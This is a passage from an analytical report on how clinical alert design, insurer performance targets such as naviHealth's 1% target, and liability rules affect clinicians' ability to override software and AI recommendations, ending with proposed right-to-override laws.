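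Brigham and Women's Hospital later made the opposite change when it switched to commercial software in 2015. The new system had no hard stops, and every drug interaction alert interrupted the clinician, with only a colour, icon and label to show its severity. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the hospital's outpatient clinics in the six months before and after the switch. The old system had blocked clinicians from prescribing the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the muscle relaxant tizanidine, but under the new one they accepted only 8 of 37 warnings about the pair. Acceptance also fell for pairs that clinicians could override in both systems, such as ciprofloxacin with warfarin (from 31.7% to 17.9%).

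Wright and colleagues believe that the loss of tiering mattered most. Nine months after the switch, the hospital halved the number of interrupting interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most serious ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, so the number of alerts seems to have mattered little. However, the switch also made override reasons optional, and showing warnings later and in batches may have contributed too. Wright and colleagues also cite the 2009 figures as if one system had improved after adding tiers, but the figures come from two hospitals.

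Tiering has a good chance of improving control at the top level, where an expert panel has decided that patients should never take the drugs together, so doctors should be right to accept nearly every extra warning they accept there. The risk is putting a serious warning in too low a tier. In 2004, Partners showed warnings about warfarin with ciprofloxacin or levofloxacin only as text, and 802 of them appeared in a year. A decade later, the same warnings interrupted doctors and required a reason.

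### Hard stops

The best experiment on hard stops concerns the drug pair in the warfarin example. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that began at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in August 2006. Pharmacists there already phoned clinicians who ordered warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but some clinicians kept prescribing both. The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners either to keep receiving the phone calls or to receive an alert that blocked the order.

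The alert was a near hard stop. Clinicians could get past it only by calling the pharmacy or by stating in the window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They gave that reason only seven times.

Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), meaning they did not enter it again within ten minutes. In the control group, they dropped 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered the alert (13.5%). The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, though the groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds of reordering. The share of orders that clinicians re-entered was about half as large with the alert (43%) as in the control group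 (86.5%).

The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

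The four patients were about one in thirteen of the 52 whose orders set off the alert. The trial showed that the alert changed what doctors did, but not whether patients were better off, because nobody counted how many bleeds it prevented or how many of the dropped orders had been safe. The careful doctor in the warfarin example, whose patient had no other suitable tablet, would have had to phone the pharmacy before she could treat the infection. The hurried doctor might have cancelled the antibiotic and forgotten to replace it.

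A hard stop prevents both justified and unjustified overrides, so it suits cases where almost no override could be justified. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom said that hospitals should use such alerts "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

The results across a wider range of uses are encouraging but incomplete. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a 2018 review of 32 articles by Powers and colleagues. Hard stops improved the delivery of care in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it, and improved patients' health in half of the studies that measured it. They did better than alerts that clinicians could override in three of four direct comparisons, but none of the four compared how often patients were harmed.

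Some clinicians avoided the hard stops. In one study, doctors stopped using a note template because it required them to record the aim of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the alert's threshold. A false entry does more damage than an override because it hides the disagreement and leaves a wrong value in the record for the next clinician.

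### Interruption and the messenger

An alert that interrupts is harder to miss, but it also breaks a doctor's concentration. In the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only interrupting alerts have support from randomised trials. Every study of passive alerts in the review had positive results, but none was randomised.

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) seems to contradict this, but its results show more about who delivers the advice than about interruption. It reviewed 39 articles, leaving out hard stops. In the 22 studies that searched patients' records for changes to the prescription, prescribers accepted 39% of advice from windows that interrupted them and 62% of advice that reached them in other ways. This comparison included only seven alternatives to interrupting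 windows: four sent the alerts to pharmacists, two used fax or mail, and one let prescribers start the check themselves.

Hussain and colleagues concluded that sending alerts to the right profession was the only feature that appeared to raise acceptance. Pharmacists can discard irrelevant warnings before contacting the doctor, so sending alerts to them should raise acceptance of valid advice more than of invalid advice. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* offers some support. Prescribers at the teaching hospital it studied overrode most of the very severe interaction alerts but accepted most of the recommendations that pharmacists made after reviewing overrides. This review takes pharmacists' time, and a warning that arrives after the patient has taken the drug may be too late.

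The way researchers count acceptance can also make one design look better than another. Some count clicks in the alert window, while others check whether the prescription changed afterwards. In three studies that did both, checking prescriptions gave much higher rates, such as 47% instead of 18%. That method includes changes that doctors might have made anyway, while counting clicks leaves out a dose that the doctor lowers a minute later. In Seoul, clicks overstated acceptance because doctors often prescribed the same drug again after accepting an alert.

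### Timing

A warning is easier for a doctor to heed when it appears as she selects a drug than when it appears as she signs the order. By the time she signs, she has already chosen the dose and perhaps explained the treatment to the patient. The old Boston software showed warnings at drug selection and its replacement showed them at signing, but so much else changed that nobody can say how much the delay contributed. Penda Health moved its AI checks earlier but did not test the effect of timing separately.

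A warning can appear too early. One about a high dose, for example, is needless if it appears before the doctor has entered the lower dose she intends. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that hospitals judge an interruption by both the danger it warns of and the priority of the work it disturbs. That standard justifies a warning of a fatal allergy at any time but not a vaccine reminder during an emergency.

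### Required reasons

Requiring doctors to give a reason for each override is meant to make them reconsider and to show reviewers why they disagreed. Hussain and colleagues found no clear evidence that the requirement leads doctors to accept more recommendations. It slows every override, including justified ones, so even a rise in acceptance would not show that doctors were making better decisions.

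Doctors can also satisfy the requirement without explaining anything. In the Boston study by Slight and colleagues, where prescribers broke most of their promises to monitor, they chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and typed an explanation for only 18 of those 98.

The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert can still help a hospital improve it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* concerns a prompt to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and the most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement. If they usually did so, the hospital could wait for a second reading before showing the prompt. Some doctors also wrote that another physician was responsible or that the patient could not tolerate the drug, and better software might take both into account.

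An override reason would be more useful if selecting it started the action it describes. In the system Paterno describes, when a doctor chose to stop the patient's existing drug, the system immediately opened an order to stop it, which she had to confirm. A hospital could treat "will monitor" the same way, by opening an order for the clotting test. The doctor could still override the alert, but the patient would be more likely to get the test that made the override safe.

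### Patient-specific content

Software often gives irrelevant warnings because it ignores facts in the patient's record. *Overall performance* attributes false alarms to missing data, such as the patient's QT interval, and to checking for drug interactions over too long a period. Half of the very severe alerts at the hospital it studied were for one combination of two types of anticoagulant.

Using patient data to filter alerts can greatly raise the acceptance rate. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a 2022 review of 60 articles, includes a hospital that began to use recent blood tests to grade warnings about drugs that raise potassium. The number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and acceptance rose from 24.4% to 87.6%. But these figures imply that accepted alerts also fell, from about 356 to 78. If the two periods are comparable, doctors no longer received about 280 warnings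 that they would have accepted before. Most of those may have been unnecessary, but the acceptance rate does not measure whether any had protected a patient.

Duke and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which the alert displayed the patient's potassium level. Doctors accepted fewer warnings when the level was low. The review calls this fall in acceptance unexpected, but a drug that raises potassium is less dangerous to a patient whose level is low. Doctors may therefore have used the number to reject warnings that did not apply, which would improve their control even though acceptance fell. Duke and colleagues suggested that many patients with high potassium were already on dialysis and closely monitored, so their doctors may have needed the warning less.

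The evidence on most other features is thin. The review lists 75 factors that might affect acceptance, but researchers had tested only 12 by deliberately changing them. One team changed the severity levels, the display, the use of patient data and two other features at the same time. Prescribers became four times as likely to accept an alert, but the study can't show which of the five changes was responsible.

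### Ready alternatives and endorsements

An alert can also offer a substitute, such as a button that lowers the dose or orders a different antibiotic. This makes good advice easier to follow because the doctor does not have to work out the replacement herself. Hussain and colleagues found that such shortcuts were common but did not clearly raise acceptance. Studies can also overstate the effect of shortcuts, because researchers count clicks in the alert window, and shortcuts move corrections there that doctors would otherwise make elsewhere.

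Related evidence comes from attempts to reduce unnecessary tests and drugs. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reports favourable results for ready-made order sets and preference lists in 5 of 13 studies, and for alerts in 12 of 28, fewer than half in each case. A ready-made order also differs from a substitute that appears inside a warning.

Offering a substitute also makes bad advice easier to follow. In the warfarin example, the bacteria were resistant to the other tablets the patient could take. A button that switched her to one of them would have removed the interaction but left the infection untreated. Before offering a substitute, the software should check it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and laboratory results.

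Hospitals can also make alerts more persuasive. Chattopadhyay et al. (2018) designed 11 types of interaction alert with different cues meant to build trust. In a laboratory study, physicians were less likely to override alerts that carried either an expert endorsement with data or advice from peers than they were to override the usual alerts. But a department head's endorsement would probably also make a mistaken warning more persuasive, unless the department head had checked that the warning applied to the patient.

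### Explanations of AI recommendations

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can tell good AI recommendations from bad ones. This works only if the explanations for wrong recommendations look worse than those for right ones. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows a rough check, because physicians judged the sources behind both right and wrong answers.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
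|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When sources seemed to support an answer, physicians' acceptance of right answers was 43 percentage points higher, and their rate of harmful changes of mind was 57 points higher. Apparent support helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as physicians saw it for 71% of the right answers in the table and 48% of the wrong ones. But a physician who relied on it alone would still have adopted almost half of the wrong answers. Everyone in the experiment saw sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding them raised the catch rate.

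The skin study that Columbia described shows how a rise in average accuracy can hide a loss of control. Explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13% when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 21% when the advice was wrong. If those figures are percentage points and the AI is right nine times in ten, explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy by almost ten points while making them worse at catching errors. Physicians did not lose accuracy in this way, but there is no sign that explanations helped them catch more errors either.

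### Displayed uncertainty

An AI system can also show how confident it is, which could direct a clinician's limited attention to the cases that need it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a radiologist has time to examine 100 carefully. If she picks them at random, she will find about five errors. If the system marks 100 recommendations as uncertain and 30 of the errors are among them, she can find 30. This helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. If only five errors were among the uncertain cases, she would do no better than by picking at random.

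Even a good label may lead clinicians to stop checking the outputs it marks as certain. In this example, 20 errors would remain among the other 900. The coloured alerts at Penda Health pose the same problem, since a clinician who assumed a green diagnosis was safe would have been wrong about one visit in five.

None of the experiments described here compared clinicians who saw an AI's confidence score with clinicians who did not, so they do not show whether displaying the score helps clinicians catch a larger share of its errors. A hospital can check part of the case for displaying the score without involving clinicians, by counting how many of the system's past errors had low confidence scores.

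### The clinician's own judgement first

Some designs hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded her own. She can then compare the AI's answer with her independent view and look again at the cases where they differ. The skin study supports this mechanism, since physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

Clinicians who defer less to a system do not necessarily make better decisions. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and recording her own answer first makes a doctor 10 percentage points more likely to override both right and wrong recommendations. Per 1,000 recommendations, she would catch five more errors but reject 95 more correct answers. The design helps only if it makes her keep her own answer mainly when that answer is right.

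Physicians in the dermatology experiment, who all answered first, did show this ability. They kept their answer nearly twice as often when they were right and the AI was wrong as in the reverse case. But nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the order may not be the reason. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders, and clinicians scored slightly lower when they gave their opinion first. Those are overall scores, not rates of catching AI errors, but they don't support the idea that going first makes clinicians more accurate.

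Recording a first answer also makes oversight easier to measure. If a radiologist sees the AI's output at once and agrees with it, the hospital cannot tell whether she read the scan or merely accepted the result. If her first answer is on file, the hospital can count how often the AI changed her mind and, once the diagnosis is known, how often the change was a mistake. But she has to read every scan in full, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

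| Feature | Effect on behaviour | Effect on correctness | Harms, known or likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiering | Higher acceptance of grave and moderate alerts | Not measured; probably better for pairs that no patient should take | Doctors may miss a danger placed too low |
| Hard stop | Large fall in blocked orders, fading with time | Not measured in the warfarin trial | Delayed treatment, false entries, avoided templates |
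| Interruption | Changes prescribing in randomised trials | Unclear | Broken concentration, alert fatigue |
| Advice through a pharmacist | Higher acceptance | Probably better, because pharmacists filter it | Staff time, possible delay |
| Earlier timing | Probably higher acceptance, never isolated | Unknown | Warnings before the order is complete |
| Required reason | No clear change | No evidence of improvement | Lost time, meaningless entries, promises nobody keeps |
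| Patient-specific content | Much higher acceptance after filtering, lower in one trial of displayed results | Probably better if the data are sound | Loss of some useful warnings |
| Ready alternative | Mixed | Depends on the substitute | Easy adoption of an unsuitable drug |
| Endorsement | Fewer overrides in a laboratory study | Not shown | Undeserved trust in wrong alerts |
| AI explanation | More agreement when it seems convincing | No proven rise in the catch rate; worse for laypeople when the AI is wrong | Persuasive errors |
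| Displayed uncertainty | Should shift attention to doubtful cases | Untested in these experiments | Less checking of confident errors |
| Own judgement first | Less deference to the AI | No proven rise in the catch rate | More time, rejection of good advice |

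## How employers, insurers and liability affect the use of the right

A clinician who has read a scan herself and thinks the AI model is wrong still has to decide whether to say so. Her employer may track how often she disagrees with the model, and a jury may later ask why she ignored it. In the best-documented example of employer pressure, an American health insurer gave staff a numerical target for staying close to a model's predictions.

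### The 1% target at naviHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, owns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Most of these patients have Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public insurance scheme for older people. NaviHealth's model, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients to estimate how many days she will spend in a nursing home.

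A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), coordinators may approve a longer stay but may not deny one. A coordinator who cannot tell whether more care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. On paper, coordinators can therefore override the model by approving more days than it predicts.

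Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT obtained internal documents that show how naviHealth limited this freedom. Their articles, which appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, report that in 2022 the company told coordinators to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the model's prediction. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The 1% target allows her fewer than five extra days among all of them. If she approves another week for a man who has caught pneumonia, other patients have to leave earlier than predicted for her to meet the target.

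The target would also penalise bad luck. If the predictions were right on average but individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days, a coordinator with 400 patients a year would still exceed the target about a third of the time by chance. The predictions also may not reflect what patients need. Ziad Obermeyer told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on family support and ability to pay, so a model trained on past stays is fitted to when people left, including those who left because they ran out of money.

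Three former coordinators told STAT that they could be disciplined for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. The company replied that it judged employees on several measures, not on the target alone, and that it did not apply the target to individual patients.

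### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by the industry critic Potter (2026). His estate and other patients or their representatives sued in November 2023.

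The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the model. It cites STAT for the target and the discipline. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who reviewed documents from three insurers, also relied on STAT for this point. The public evidence about the target therefore comes from one set of documents and three former employees.

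The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate for the model, is much weaker evidence. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a report on a different kind of insurance. According to Potter, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials in 2023.

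UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It told the court that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. It also offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

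Even if all of this is true, the target could still affect who receives care. Coordinators decide which cases reach a medical director and, according to UnitedHealth, use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's stay. A coordinator under pressure to meet the target might refer a doubtful case that she would otherwise have approved. The medical director could then judge the case independently and deny it.

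In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the nH Predict model estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. In records obtained by STAT, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when arguing that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, and a federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The case shows how a prediction can enter a physician's reasoning, but it doesn't show that UnitedHealth's medical directors relied on the model.

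The Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's initial denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% of requests in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The timing suggests that naviHealth's management may have contributed to the rise, but UnitedHealth also changed other procedures in those years, and it says nH Predict did not decide admissions.

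| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth set targets of 3% and then 1% | Internal documents that STAT obtained | The company acknowledges the 1% target but says it was one of several measures |
| Staff who missed the target risked dismissal | Accounts of three former employees | UnitedHealth says it did not judge staff on the target alone |
| Denials for nursing facilities rose ninefold | The insurer's own data, analysed by Senate staff | Documented, but the cause is not established |
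| The model replaced physicians in coverage decisions | The plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth denies it, and no court has ruled on it |

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records from November 2017 onward of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations on this care. The court called these records "directly relevant" but did not yet rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

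In its latest ruling, the *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The new defence concerns whether patients can claim damages based on premiums filed with regulators. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and it had not found that UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

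### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject their system's output, but seem to have spent almost no time deciding whether to do so. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 with a system called PxDx, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna covers for it, and sends mismatches to a doctor. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

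At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Reading each claim for one minute would have taken 5,000 hours. A doctor could in principle have picked out a claim and approved it, but 1.2 seconds was too short to examine the claim first.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx uses simple sorting technology to match codes, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill, however. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who approves denials in batches has no more control over a table of codes than over a neural network.

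The average comes from documents that ProPublica obtained, not from a court's finding, and it doesn't show whether Cigna told its doctors to work so fast. Potter notes that Cigna is fighting a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that its doctors denied about one claim a second.

The Senate staff found a subtler pressure at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. In a 2022 email, a manager discussed reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctor-reviewers and implied that the doctors' denial rates would help show whether this had worked. If a referral looks unnecessary whenever the doctor approves the care, every approval counts against whoever made the referral. The Senate staff thought this could increase the pressure on doctors to deny care.

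### Whom jurors blame

Clinicians also have to consider how a jury would see their decision. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed diagnosis. About half read about a brain bleed and half about lung cancer. The researchers varied only what participants learned about an AI system, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

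| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who rejected correct AI advice fared worse than one who had no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave her little protection, since the small differences from having no AI could be due to chance. Telling participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false removed the extra blame in the bleed case. In the cancer case it reduced the blame by less, and that reduction could be due to chance. A hospital that measures how often its system raises false alarms could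 therefore help a clinician defend a reasonable override.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four accounts in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care gave the physician no similar protection.

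In both experiments, people read a short account alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Many malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Neither experiment measured how clinicians respond to the risk of blame, and that response depends on what they believe jurors will do.

### The course that is easier to defend

These results suggest that fear of liability will often push clinicians towards agreeing with AI. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a bleed flagged by the AI faces a serious lawsuit, whereas wrongly confirming one exposes the patient to another scan and some worry, which is much less likely to end in court.

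Suppose juries would side with the patient in 10% of cases over a false alarm, and in cases over a missed bleed at the rates found in the experiment. A radiologist who cared only about losing in court would report the scan as clear if she thought the chance of a bleed was below a certain limit. That limit is the rate for false alarms divided by the sum of the two rates. Without AI, the rate for missed bleeds is 56.3%, so the limit is 10/(10 + 56.3), or about 15%. The limit is about 12% if the AI has flagged a bleed and about 17% if it has found nothing.

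The AI's opinion moves the limit by only a few points. In all three cases, fear of a lawsuit would make her report a bleed she thought very unlikely, which means accepting the AI's flag if it raises one and overriding the AI if it finds nothing. Liability could therefore raise or lower her override rate, depending on which errors the system makes.

The endocrinologist assessing the suspicious thyroid nodule has the same reason to accept the AI's warning. At naviHealth, providing less care was easier for the coordinator, because extra days counted against them.

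### A ban on retaliation

The ban on retaliation in the federal Right to Override Act would probably protect coordinators like Lynch, because the bill includes professionals who decide for insurers whether to cover a treatment. California's AB 2575 would not have helped her, since it covered only workers who provide direct patient care. It also banned only retaliation "based solely on" an override, and naviHealth had another reason to dismiss her, which was her late paperwork.

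Under the federal bill's easier standard of proof, the missed target would be good evidence that approving longer stays contributed to her dismissal. NaviHealth would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the paperwork alone.

This would make a coordinator's job safer, but the company might still keep the target. STAT estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year by restricting nursing home stays. The bill's maximum fine for a first violation is $76,987, so a hundred such violations would cost the company at most $7.7 million in fines, although employees could also sue. A ban on performance targets that reward agreement with a model would address the cause more directly, and it could help coordinators before any of them lost their jobs.

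Neither kind of ban gives anyone more time. One coordinator told STAT of having 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A coordinator with that workload may follow the prediction because she hasn't had time to check it.

### A ban on the "failure to override" defence

AB 2575 would also have barred the "failure to override" defence. This would mainly have changed the incentives of hospitals and developers. A developer that cannot defeat a claim by blaming the nurse has more reason to fix a model that misses sepsis, and a hospital has more reason to check the model before buying it.

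The nurse would gain less. A court could still find her partly at fault, and her employer could still discipline her unless another law prevented it. The ban would also apply only when she had followed wrong advice. If she rejected a correct sepsis warning, neither the developer nor the hospital would need the defence, because their system was right. The ban would therefore make it somewhat safer for her to agree with the AI but would not change the risk of overriding it.

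### Shared liability

Making developers and hospitals pay part of the damages raises the same difficulty. Suppose a clinician loses 100 units, in money and reputation, whether she wrongly rejects the AI's advice or wrongly accepts it. If she considers only her own risk, she overrides when she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose the developer and hospital bear 60% of the loss when she follows wrong advice. Her own loss in that case falls to 40, but she still loses 100 if she rejects correct advice. She then overrides only if she thinks the chance that the AI is wrong is at least 100/140, or about 71%.

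Shared liability could still help patients by making developers more careful, but it should reduce the clinician's loss both for wrongly accepting the software's advice and for wrongly rejecting it. One way is to make the hospital responsible for the joint decision in either case. The hospital could then recover money from the developer if the software was defective, and it would have a financial reason to improve both the software and the staffing.

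European law is moving towards greater liability for developers. The EU's revised directive on defective products, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. This makes it easier to sue a developer over a faulty model, but it does little to protect a doctor who rejected the output of a sound one.

### Evidence from related laws

No study has measured the effect of a law that protects clinicians who override AI. Neither the federal bill nor AB 2575 has become law. The best available evidence concerns other legal protections, and it is mixed.

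Three American states made it much harder to sue emergency doctors by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared Medicare patients' visits in those states with visits in neighbouring states, before and after the change. Doctors did not order fewer CT or MRI scans or admit fewer patients in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in one state and did not clearly change in the other two. The doctors may have doubted that the law would protect them, or ordered scans out of habit or caution.

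Complete immunity seems to have more effect than a partial defence. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a rule that prevents active-duty American soldiers from suing over treatment at military hospitals. Immunity reduced the intensity of inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests doctors respond modestly to liability, and that a partial defence might change little.

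Fear of losing a job may matter more. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied increases in American unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly for workers. Employees made more complaints about workplace safety after benefits rose. A ban on retaliation might also encourage overrides, but only if clinicians trust it. Enforcing a ban through a lawsuit can take years, whereas unemployment benefits arrive within weeks of a dismissal.

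A legal right can do little at first to protect the people who use it. In 2009, two nurses in Winkler County, Texas, reported a doctor to the state medical board. Texas law protected them for doing so, but their hospital dismissed them and prosecutors charged them with misusing official information. Prosecutors dropped the case against one nurse, a jury acquitted the other in 2010, and the two later won a settlement. A colleague watching this would have learned that the law might eventually compensate her for speaking up, but that she could first lose her job and spend a year worrying.

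Texas also has a law closer to a right to override. A nurse who believes an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor", which means asking a committee of nurses to review the assignment. Her employer may not punish her for making the request in good faith. Researchers could compare how often nurses use this protection in hospitals with different staffing and management, and how often reviewers agree with their objections.

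A study of an override law would need the same kind of review. If a state banned retaliation and overrides rose by half, both supporters and opponents could claim the law had done what they predicted. Hospitals would have to start measuring catch rates and false override rates before the ban took effect, and the study would have to compare the changes with those in a state without such a law.
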